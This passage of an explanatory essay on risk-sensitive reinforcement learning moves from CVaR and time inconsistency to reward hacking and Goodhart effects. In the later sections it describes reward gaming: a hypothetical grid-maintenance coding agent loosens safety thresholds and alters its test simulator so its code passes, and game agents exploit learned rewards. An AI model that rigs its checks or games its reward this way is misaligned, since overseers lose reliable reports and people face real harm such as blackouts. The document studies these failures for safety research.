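Howard and Matheson first applied exponential utility to sequential decisions in 1972. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, it remains the most widely used risk measure for such problems, mainly because the mathematics stays manageable. Under the exact formula, the train scores better than the road once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.026. The approximation gives a threshold of 0.031 because it ignores that the road's large deviations are all delays. Exponential utility is an ordinary expected utility, so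 a designer who uses it is still maximizing an average.

Value at risk is a quantile of the return. At level $\tau$ it is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(G) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(G \leq z) \geq \tau\}.$$

The road's value at risk is −60 at any level up to 20% and −20 above it, so the choice changes at 20%. Maximising value at risk is close to the reverse of the on-time arrival problem. The designer fixes the probability of success, and the agent looks for the earliest arrival time it can meet with that probability.

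However, value at risk does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond its cutoff are. At the 30% level, the road would score −20 even if a jam lasted ten hours. Value at risk can also discourage spreading risk. Suppose each courier has a 4% chance of losing a parcel. At the 5% level, sending all the goods in one parcel has a value at risk of zero. Splitting them into two parcels sent with independent couriers raises the chance of losing at least half to 7.8%, so the value at risk rises to half the goods.

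CVaR avoids both problems by averaging over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du.$$

The worst 20% of road trips are the ones with traffic jams, so the road scores −60. The worst 50% also include some clear trips and average 36 minutes.

| Measure | Road | 32-minute train | The train wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | $-28 - 256\lambda$ | −32 | $\lambda > 0.016$ |
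| Exponential utility | $-\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln(0.8e^{20\alpha} + 0.2e^{60\alpha})$ | −32 | $\alpha >$ about 0.026 |
| Value at risk | −60 if $\tau \leq 0.2$, otherwise −20 | −32 | $\tau \leq 0.2$ |
| CVaR | −60 if $\tau \leq 0.2$, otherwise $-20 - 8/\tau$ | −32 | $\tau < 2/3$ |

CVaR also gives some protection against wrong probabilities. It equals the lowest average return the agent could get if the true probability of each outcome were at most $1/\tau$ times the designer's estimate. With $\tau = 0.5$, for instance, the chance of a jam could be as high as 40% instead of 20%, and the road would then average 36 minutes, which is its CVaR. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a similar equivalence for a whole family of measures that includes exponential utility. For a designer who distrusts their estimates, this may be a better reason to use CVaR than dislike of risk.

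### What the measures leave out

None of the four formulas contains the traveller's target. Over the worst 20% of outcomes, CVaR is −60 for the road and −32 for the train, so it favours the train, which is right for a traveller who has to arrive within 35 minutes. If the target is 25 minutes, CVaR still favours the train, although the train can't meet the target and the road would meet it 80% of the time. The designer could make CVaR favour the road by raising $\tau$ above 2/3, but would first have to work out which choice is right.

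So a measure of risk doesn't solve the problem of an unknown threshold. It is more useful when the designer is worried about the tail of the distribution, and when outcomes keep getting worse further into that tail.

Estimating the tail is hard too. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that an arbitrarily small amount of contamination in the data can move CVaR by any amount. Suppose a planner has records of 1,000 road trips, 200 of them 60-minute jams, and someone has entered one of the jams as 60,000 minutes. The average of the worst 20% rises from 60 minutes to about 360, while value at risk at the same level stays at 60. The ordinary mean also rises, from 28 to about 88. Some researchers count this sensitivity in CVaR's favour because an extreme record may be a real disaster, but whether it is an advantage depends on whether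 the outliers are mistakes.

### An objective modelled on people

If an agent acts for a particular person, the designer could try to copy that person's attitude to risk. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, looked for signs of CVaR in the choices of 792 people who played a simple two-decision game for small rewards. A model in which players cared about a lower tail explained the choices of about 40% of them better than one in which they cared about the mean, but the improvement across all players was slight.

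Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in its full form in 1992, is a richer description. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point $x_0$. They tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, and losses weigh more. They also overrate small probabilities. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximise the resulting value of the return $X$:

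$$\int_0^\infty w_+\big(\mathbb{P}(u^+(X) > z)\big)\,dz - \int_0^\infty w_-\big(\mathbb{P}(u^-(X) > z)\big)\,dz.$$

Here $u^+$ is the value of a gain, $u^-$ is the size of a loss, and $w_+$ and $w_-$ distort the probabilities. Without the distortions, the formula reduces to an ordinary expected utility. A common choice is $u^+ = (x - x_0)^{0.88}$ for gains and $u^- = 2.25\,(x_0 - x)^{0.88}$ for losses.

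Unlike the four measures above, this objective can include the target, as its reference point. In the undistorted version, with the reference point at the 35-minute deadline, the road scores about 1.0 and the 32-minute train 2.6, so the agent correctly takes the train. With the reference point at the 25-minute record, the road scores −7.0 and the train −12.5, so the agent correctly takes the road. But the 27-minute train scores −4.1 with the 25-minute target, so the agent would wrongly choose it over the road. The objective treats missing the record by two minutes as a small loss, while the designer considers it a complete failure.

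Lepel and Barakat's training method adapts policy gradients, in which the agent runs many episodes and makes the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. Standard policy gradients weight each episode by its return. Lepel and Barakat's weight also depends on how that return ranks among the current policy's returns, so the algorithm sorts a batch of episodes before each update. They prove that the method converges, though possibly to a policy that is better only than similar policies.

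Because cumulative prospect theory distorts probabilities, tossing a coin between two policies can be better than following either one alone, which is never true under expected utility. The best policy may therefore have to act at random. The agent also needs to know its reward so far and the time, but Lepel and Barakat prove that it needs no more of the history than that.

An agent shouldn't necessarily copy these habits. A person who overrates a 1% chance may regret the resulting choices, and might prefer an assistant that didn't make the same mistake.

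### How an agent learns to maximise CVaR

Ordinary dynamic programming fails for CVaR when there is more than one decision, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. The usual remedy starts from another formula for CVaR, which Farhi also gives:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b \left( b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \right).$$

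The number $b$ is a target for the return, and the expected value on the right is the average shortfall below it. For the road with $\tau = 0.5$, the best target is −20. The average shortfall is 0.2 × 40 = 8, and −20 − 8/0.5 gives −36, as before. An agent can use the formula in three steps:

1. Fix a target $b$.
2. Find the policy with the smallest average shortfall. The agent tracks how much return it still needs, just as a traveller with a deadline tracks the time left.
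3. Compute the value of the bracket, try other targets, and keep the best.

The second step is an ordinary expected-utility problem with a payoff function that rises in a straight line up to $b$ and is flat beyond it. CVaR is therefore closer to expected utility than it looks. The designer chooses $\tau$, and the search over targets determines where the curve bends. In Ávila Pires and colleagues' framework, the target is a choice of starting stock, so an agent trained for all starting stocks has solved the second step for every $b$.

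This is harder when the risk measure covers only a small fraction of the worst outcomes. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) bounds how much an approximate version of the method can lose. For CVaR, which averages the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes, the bound multiplies errors in the learned returns by up to $2/\tau$, which is 40 when $\tau$ is 5%. Actual losses may be much smaller than this worst case.

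In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each state and action, instead of only the average. It can store this estimate as a list of equally likely returns. For the road, a list of five would be −60, −20, −20, −20 and −20. After each step, the agent takes the list for the next state and action, discounts every entry, adds the reward it just received, and moves its current list towards the result. The five entries still average −28, but the list also shows that the worst fifth of returns is −60.

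An agent that can see the spread still needs a way to use it over several decisions. If it takes the obvious approach of choosing, at each state, the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the episode, its later choices can conflict with its earlier plan.

### A plan that the agent abandons halfway

In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent optimizes for the worst 10% of outcomes. It makes a move that ends the game with 2 points 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a second decision. There, the agent can take 0 points for certain or choose a gamble that gives 1 point with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

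When the agent plans at the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are the cases in which it reaches the second decision. These cases average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 if it plans to gamble there and 0 if it plans to play safe, so the best plan is to gamble.

But suppose the agent reaches the second decision and applies its rule again. The worst 10% of what can now happen is −2 if it gambles and 0 if it plays safe, so it changes its plan and plays safe. Economists call this time inconsistency. The agent has learned only that it had some bad luck, which its plan already allowed for, yet it has swapped a policy worth 0.7 at the start for one worth 0.

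An agent with a running target keeps to its plan. In this example, a target of 1 point gives the highest score. At the second decision, the average shortfall below 1 is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 if the agent gambles and 1 if it plays safe, so it gambles as planned.

The drawback is that the agent's behavior can look reckless to an observer who missed its earlier moves. Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent on a grid that could exit on the right for 3 points or on the left for −2. Each move could make it slip down a row, slips were twice as likely when it moved right, and it lost 15 points if it fell off the bottom. An agent that judged every move by the worst 18% of outcomes, as measured from the start, kept heading right even along the bottom row. If it had started in the bottom row with the same rule, it would have headed left and accepted the −2.

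Moghimi and colleagues note that all policies may score equally on CVaR once the agent has collected enough reward. At that point nothing can take it below the target, so every policy has a shortfall of zero. A designer can avoid this by having the agent maximise a weighted sum of CVaR and the mean.

### Nested measures

Another solution is to apply the measure of risk again at every step. If $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ are the rewards, nested CVaR is

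$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big[R_1 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau[R_2 + \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau[R_3 + \cdots]]\big],$$

where each inner term depends on what the agent knows by then. The agent can work backwards as usual because the value of a state depends only on what follows it, and it never has a reason to abandon its plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under a few further conditions, every time-consistent measure has to be a chain of one-step measures like this. Researchers use such chains in practice, for instance to hedge financial contracts in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026).

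Nested CVaR becomes more pessimistic with each step. Consider a trip over two roads, each of which independently takes 20 minutes, or 60 with probability 0.2. The worst 20% of trips average 88 minutes. Nested CVaR at 20% gives 120 minutes, but this is the time when both roads are jammed, which happens on only 4% of trips. A designer who wanted protection against the worst 20% of trips would get a much stricter criterion.

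The problem gets worse with longer chains of decisions. Gagne and Dayan extended their example so that, after reaching the second decision, the agent also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending with −5. If it then planned to play safe, the worst 10% of outcomes, measured from the start, would average −0.005. Nested CVaR scores this plan at −5, so the agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid it. On the grid, the nested agent gave up immediately.

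Shapiro and Li cite proofs that very few risk measures depend only on the final return and are still consistent. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and meet four standard conditions, including that doubling all the stakes doubles the risk. Among these, only the mean and the worst case can be split into a chain of steps without changing their value.

Exponential utility is also consistent, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) chooses it for this reason. The average of $e^{-\alpha G}$ over all outcomes equals the average of its later averages, so judging risk halfway and then again from the start gives the same answer as judging it once. The drawback is that exponential utility breaks the condition about doubling, since the degree of risk aversion depends on the absolute size of the stakes. A gambler with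 this utility would stake about $0.2/\alpha$ dollars on the 60% coin with either a thousand dollars or a billion, provided they could afford it.

Consistency may also be weak evidence that a policy is good, because whether the policy still looks best halfway through depends on how the agent measures risk at that point. Shapiro and Li show that for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct later risk measures under which that policy is consistent.

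### Risk and discounting together

A designer who picks a measure of risk usually picks a discount factor too, often just to keep training stable. Moghimi and colleagues show that the two choices interact. In their example, an agent can walk to one of six targets, each further away than the last. From nearest to furthest, the rewards are 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30, with even chances wherever there are two amounts. They compared three levels of risk aversion under exponential utility, including zero, each with two kinds of discounting. One was the usual constant factor (0.8 per step). The other was hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + t$, so each extra step of delay shrinks the reward by a smaller proportion.

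The six combinations gave six different best targets. Changing from constant to hyperbolic discounting moved the risk-neutral agent from the second target to the first, the mildly risk-averse agent from the third to the fifth, and the more risk-averse agent from the fourth to the sixth. So a designer can't predict the effect of changing the discounting without knowing how risk-averse the agent is.

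Discounting also weakens risk aversion over time. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for smooth and strictly increasing payoff functions, the agent ranks actions increasingly like a risk-neutral agent as the episode goes on. Discounting shrinks later rewards until they hardly change the total, and over such a small range a smooth payoff function is nearly linear. A designer who wants an agent to stay cautious throughout a long task therefore can't rely on exponential utility of the discounted return.

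Hyperbolic discounting causes time inconsistency even without risk. Someone may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefer the $1.10 if both payments are delayed by a year. Moghimi and colleagues used 50 Atari games to compare an agent that kept to its preferences from the start of the game with one that reset them at every step. The consistent agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It still had an advantage over another inconsistent agent that could also see the time, so the extra information doesn't explain the result. They trained the agents for a fifth of the usual number of frames and ran each game three times. Because the inconsistency came from discounting, the test doesn't measure how much an agent loses by reapplying CVaR at every step.

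## Limiting how hard an uncertain reward is optimised

A risk measure such as CVaR is calculated from the scores that the agent receives, so it can protect a designer from outcomes that score badly but not from bad outcomes that score well. Some researchers think the latter are the larger danger. They expect the reward to be wrong about something important however carefully the designer shapes the reward curve, so they would limit how hard the agent optimises it.

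*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Together these changes create a serious risk of a blackout.

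A risk-averse agent would have an extra reason to rig the simulator, because scores from honest maintenance vary from month to month, while a rigged simulator gives a pass every time. The designer can forbid each trick once someone notices it, but a capable agent may have more tricks than anyone could list in advance.

### Almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, the proxy and the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

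$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if an agent can switch from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ and score higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms.

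This proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores higher on the proxy than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0) but is worth less (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general, because expected return is linear. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking an action in a state multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later visits discounted. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of an episode to choose between two policies, its expected return is therefore the average of the two policies' expected returns.

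Suppose that two reward functions never disagree in the way the definition describes, and that neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. If an agent follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise, its expected return increases linearly with $\lambda$ under each reward. If another policy had the same expected return as the mixture with $\lambda = 0.3$ under the first reward, but the mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ under the second, the two rewards would disagree about whether it beats the mixture with $\lambda = 0.4$. So every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

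This argument applies only to agents that can remember the first coin toss. Skalse and colleagues use a different proof to reach the same conclusion for policies that react only to the current state. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help either. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, but a designer would need to know a lot about the true reward to find one.

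The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference in worth is tiny. It also counts policies that are far better than their score suggests, such as a dishwashing robot's policy that solves climate change, which an agent is unlikely to stumble on. Errors in the curve count too. A penalty per minute and a reward for meeting a deadline rank the road and the slow train differently, so they are a hackable pair. The theorem means that a designer can't get a guarantee from the proxy alone, but it doesn't show how often optimisation does harm or how much.

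### Why training can help at first and then hurt

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why the true return often rises early in training and falls later. They treat a policy's visit counts as coordinates, so each policy is a point. The points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected return measures how far the policy lies in that direction.

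Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy, though more slowly, but it may now point away from the true reward and lower the true return.

Suppose an agent divides a day between two jobs and can leave part of the day idle. A full day on the first job has a proxy score of 1 and a true worth of 2, while a full day on the second has a proxy score of 2 and a true worth of 1. If the agent starts idle and follows the steepest increase in the proxy, it adds time to the second job twice as fast as to the first. When the day is full, a third of it goes to the first job and two thirds to the second, and the true worth has risen from 0 to 1.33. The agent can then raise its proxy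 score only by moving time from the first job to the second. As it does so, the score rises from 1.67 to 2 and the true worth falls to 1.

This picture also leads to a rule for when to stop. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the direction of movement and the proxy, and suppose the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. The true return can't fall as long as $\varphi + \theta$ is at most 90°. Since the score rises by $\lVert R \rVert \cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's vector, this amounts to stopping as soon as

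$$\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\text{distance moved}} < \lVert R \rVert \sin\theta.$$

In the example, the angle is about 37°, which gives a limit of 1.34. Moving time between the jobs gains only 0.71 per unit, so the agent stops when the day is full and keeps a worth of 1.33. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10° would set the limit at 0.39, and the agent would keep moving time until the worth had fallen to 1.

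Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair into a series of proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. People don't design proxies at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost this much because it stops when the return under any reward function within the angle might start to fall, even though the return under most of the others would have kept rising.

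### How a heavy tail defeats a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually limit optimisation differently. They subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the model before this stage of training. If $U$ is the score that the reward model gives, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

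where $y$ runs over the possible outputs and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is reliable for outputs like those the reference policy already produces.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true worth of an output and $X$ is the error. In one example, the error under the reference policy exceeds any level $x$ above 1 with probability $x^{-a}$, where $a$ is greater than 1. If $a = 2$, one output in 10,000 has an error above 100.

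Pick a large $x$ and a target $M$. The new policy produces outputs with errors above $x$ with probability $p = M/x$ instead of $q = x^{-a}$. Within each of the two groups, above and below $x$, it keeps the relative probabilities of outputs as they were. The outputs above $x$ have errors of at least $x$, so they contribute at least $(M/x) \cdot x = M$ to the expected score. The rest of the distribution hardly changes, so the policy gains at least about $M$. The KL cost is

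$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \ \leq\ p\ln\frac{p}{q} \ \leq\ \frac{M a \ln x}{x}.$$

The first inequality holds because the second term is negative when $p$ is greater than $q$, and the last holds because $M$ is at most $x$. Since $\ln x$ grows much more slowly than $x$, the penalty goes to zero as $x$ grows, while the gain stays at about $M$.

With an exponential tail, where the error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, the same approach requires a KL divergence of about $(M/x) \cdot x = M$. The table compares the two cases for $M = 10$, with KL divergence in nats.

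| Error level $x$ | Share of outputs above $x$ after the change | Cost, power-law tail ($a = 2$) | Cost, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

Under the exponential tail, a policy that also favours moderately large errors could gain 10 with fewer nats, but it would still need about 7.6. Under the power law, the number of nats needed can be arbitrarily small. A larger $\beta$ doesn't fix this, because it multiplies a number that goes to zero.

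In the last row, outputs with enormous errors have become ten million times more likely, but they are still so rare that they barely increase the KL divergence, which is an average over all the policy's outputs. For the same reason, the policy's true worth is almost the same as before training, provided that $V$ has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning only that training achieves nothing, since the expected score can be arbitrarily high while the outputs are on average no better than the reference model's.

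The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty would more likely raise both the score and the KL divergence, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because once the expected score is large, the agent gains more by making its rare errors even more extreme than it loses by letting its other outputs get worse.

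If the worth and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the worth has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true worth grow without bound. For example, when both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in score is a gain in worth.

This result depends heavily on the errors being independent of worth. In one counterexample, worth follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average worth have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of worth. Yet an agent that selects for ever higher scores ends up with outputs of average worth, because a very high score is more likely to come from a middling output with a large error than from an excellent one.

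### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the pieces of text such models read) and 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the written texts looked roughly normal, with light tails. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

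Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the study also included a search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but raise its expected score by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy can achieve a huge score with a tiny divergence.

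Kwa and colleagues measured scores, not errors, though a light tail in the scores makes a heavy tail in the errors unlikely. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that heavy optimisation against a reward model eventually lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because an output that exploits the reward model may also have features that people dislike. If so, testing for heavy tails would miss the main problem with these models. Other sources of reward may have different tails, and two small models provide little evidence about them.

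A cap on the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart. If scores lie between 0 and a cap $c$, a policy must move at least a share $M/c$ of its probability to gain $M$. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is then at least $2(M/c)^2$. With a cap of 100, a gain of 10 requires a divergence of at least 0.02 nats. This bound is low, but the divergence can no longer vanish for a given gain, and the gain can never exceed 100, so a large enough $\beta$ now has an effect.

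But capping the reward also changes the payoff curve. Kwa and colleagues point out that profits from trading shares are themselves heavy-tailed, and that a trading agent with a bounded reward would have no reason to care how large a huge loss was. Capping only the top of the scale flattens the curve there, so the agent becomes more risk-averse near the cap. If the designer wants the agent to beat a record but sets the cap below it, the agent has no reason to try to beat the record.

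### When the means pay better than the end

An agent can also go wrong without extreme errors. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an environment with three states. The agent begins in a waiting state with a reward of 0. To reach its goal, it must first pass through a preparatory state, where each step gives a reward of −1. It can stay in the preparatory state for any number of steps, and after the goal it returns to the waiting state.

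If the goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 1% per step, an agent that always moves on spends 98% of its time waiting and averages 0.97 per step. If the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 for each step in the preparatory state, moving on scores about 1.03 per step, while staying in the preparatory state scores 5. An agent optimising the proxy therefore stays there for good, and its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment. A proxy reward for the preparatory state of one twentieth of the goal's reward has this effect whenever the chance of leaving the waiting state is below 1 in 19 per step, however large the goal's reward is.

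Such bonuses can arise by accident when a program learns a reward function from human choices. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising state. The usual learning method assumes that they judged only what happened in the clip, so it assigns a reward to the promising state itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each clip is a single step and data are unlimited, the learned reward reflects only a state's future prospects. In their three-state example, an agent that maximises this reward stays in the preparatory state, as long as the goal is worth a little more than 1.

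Their proof covers only this example, but they expect trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit a rewarding state and can easily linger in a promising one. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. An agent in a boat-racing game similarly circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it were rewarded for short steps forward in treatment, it might keep asking patients to resist their compulsions for one minute and never help them resist for longer, because a cured patient would bring no more reward.

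### How much a designer would have to specify

These failures are mostly easy to spot and repair. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines whether a designer could specify a reward well enough for it to be safe with an extremely capable agent. Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

A policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's wishes is usually harmless, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies still. The best expected result of such a policy is called the contemporary value. A reward function chosen with no information is much more dangerous if a capable agent optimises it, because the agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The best expected result in that case is called the primordial value. The designer sets a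 threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two values, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

$$\text{bits} \ \geq\ \frac{1}{p}\, D(V^\dagger \,\Vert\, v).$$

Here $v$ is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$. $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. If $p$ is small, any single good outcome is probably out of reach, so the designer needs something like a list of $1/p$ good outcomes for at least one to be likely to be possible.

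If the threshold is 0.5, $v$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion, the divergence is about 4 bits, so the designer has to supply about 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, but a yes-or-no judgement conveys at most one bit, so it would take at least about 4 billion human judgements. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for the coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These are informal guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

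The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the reward of any other. A reward model is meant to generalise from examples, so one that worked this way would be useless. A second version of the theorem groups outcomes that have the same reward, but the agent still can't generalise from one group to another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound could stay just as high, but this relies on the extreme assumption that all outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. Neither version shows that a reward model that generalises well would need so much information.

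Goldilocks' Law is a more hopeful theorem about weaker optimisation. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some strength of KL penalty with which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. This supports limiting optimisation but doesn't establish how much, so a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell from the theorem whether the penalty is too weak.

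### A scale for catastrophe

It is hard to compare these results while "catastrophic" means different things in different papers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is the expected return if the designer deploys no agent at all. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, which they define as the one with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

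$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

A robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline by only a tiny $\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has made the world no better for the designer than a random one.

The paper calculates the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48 × 48 grid with one place the designer wants to be near and another to avoid. The baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they would make. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. The paper also argues informally, using the building game Minecraft, that a course of events that can be described very briefly would contain none of the structures players value. It defines the scale but does not prove that misaligned agents will reach any point on it.

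Catastrophic Goodhart need not count as catastrophic on this scale, because the policy is about as good as the reference model. The definition also uses an expected value, so a design that matched the baseline 99% of the time and fell to the orthogonal value otherwise would be only 0.01-catastrophic. A designer who cares whether the disaster happens at all would need to consider its probability separately.

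### Quantilisation and discounting

In catastrophic Goodhart, the KL penalty fails because it allows a few outputs to become millions of times more likely. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, directly limits how much more likely any output can become. The agent picks at random from the top-scoring few per cent of options rather than taking the best-scoring one. The options can come from a reference distribution, such as the plans people would make.

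When the agent draws from the top 1% of plans, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was before. If one in a million human plans would be disastrous, the agent picks a disastrous one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, even if all such plans have top scores. With the power-law errors from the table ($a = 2$), the top 1% of errors average 20, compared with 2 overall, so errors can raise the expected score by at most 18.

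The same limit applies to excellent plans, so one that people would think of once in a million tries remains very unlikely to be chosen. Risk also accumulates across decisions. A one in 10,000 chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions. Choosing from a smaller top fraction may not produce better plans. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors in the score are independent of a plan's worth and have a sufficiently heavier tail than worth does, the plans above a score threshold end up no better than average as the threshold rises.

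*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes an agent that gives the reward less weight only where the reward seems doubtful. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value. It discounts the reward if these estimates vary widely, which suggests that it has little experience with the action, or if human ratings of the action vary widely, which suggests that people disagree about it.

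Limiting how hard an agent optimises an uncertain reward resembles risk aversion, but it responds to the spread in what the agent and its raters believe about the reward, not the spread in outcomes. A driver who knows that a road has a 20% chance of a jam faces a lot of risk but may have no doubt about the reward for each outcome.

Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods, with the largest reduction in simple grid environments. But the experiments used three simulated annotators, so they can't show whether real people disagree where a reward is wrong. The method depends on such disagreement, or at least on large errors coming with visible uncertainty. If every rater prefers longer answers, or likes to see an agent at the top of a ladder, the ratings agree and the agent trusts a bad reward. The agent will also tend to avoid good actions that are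 unfamiliar.

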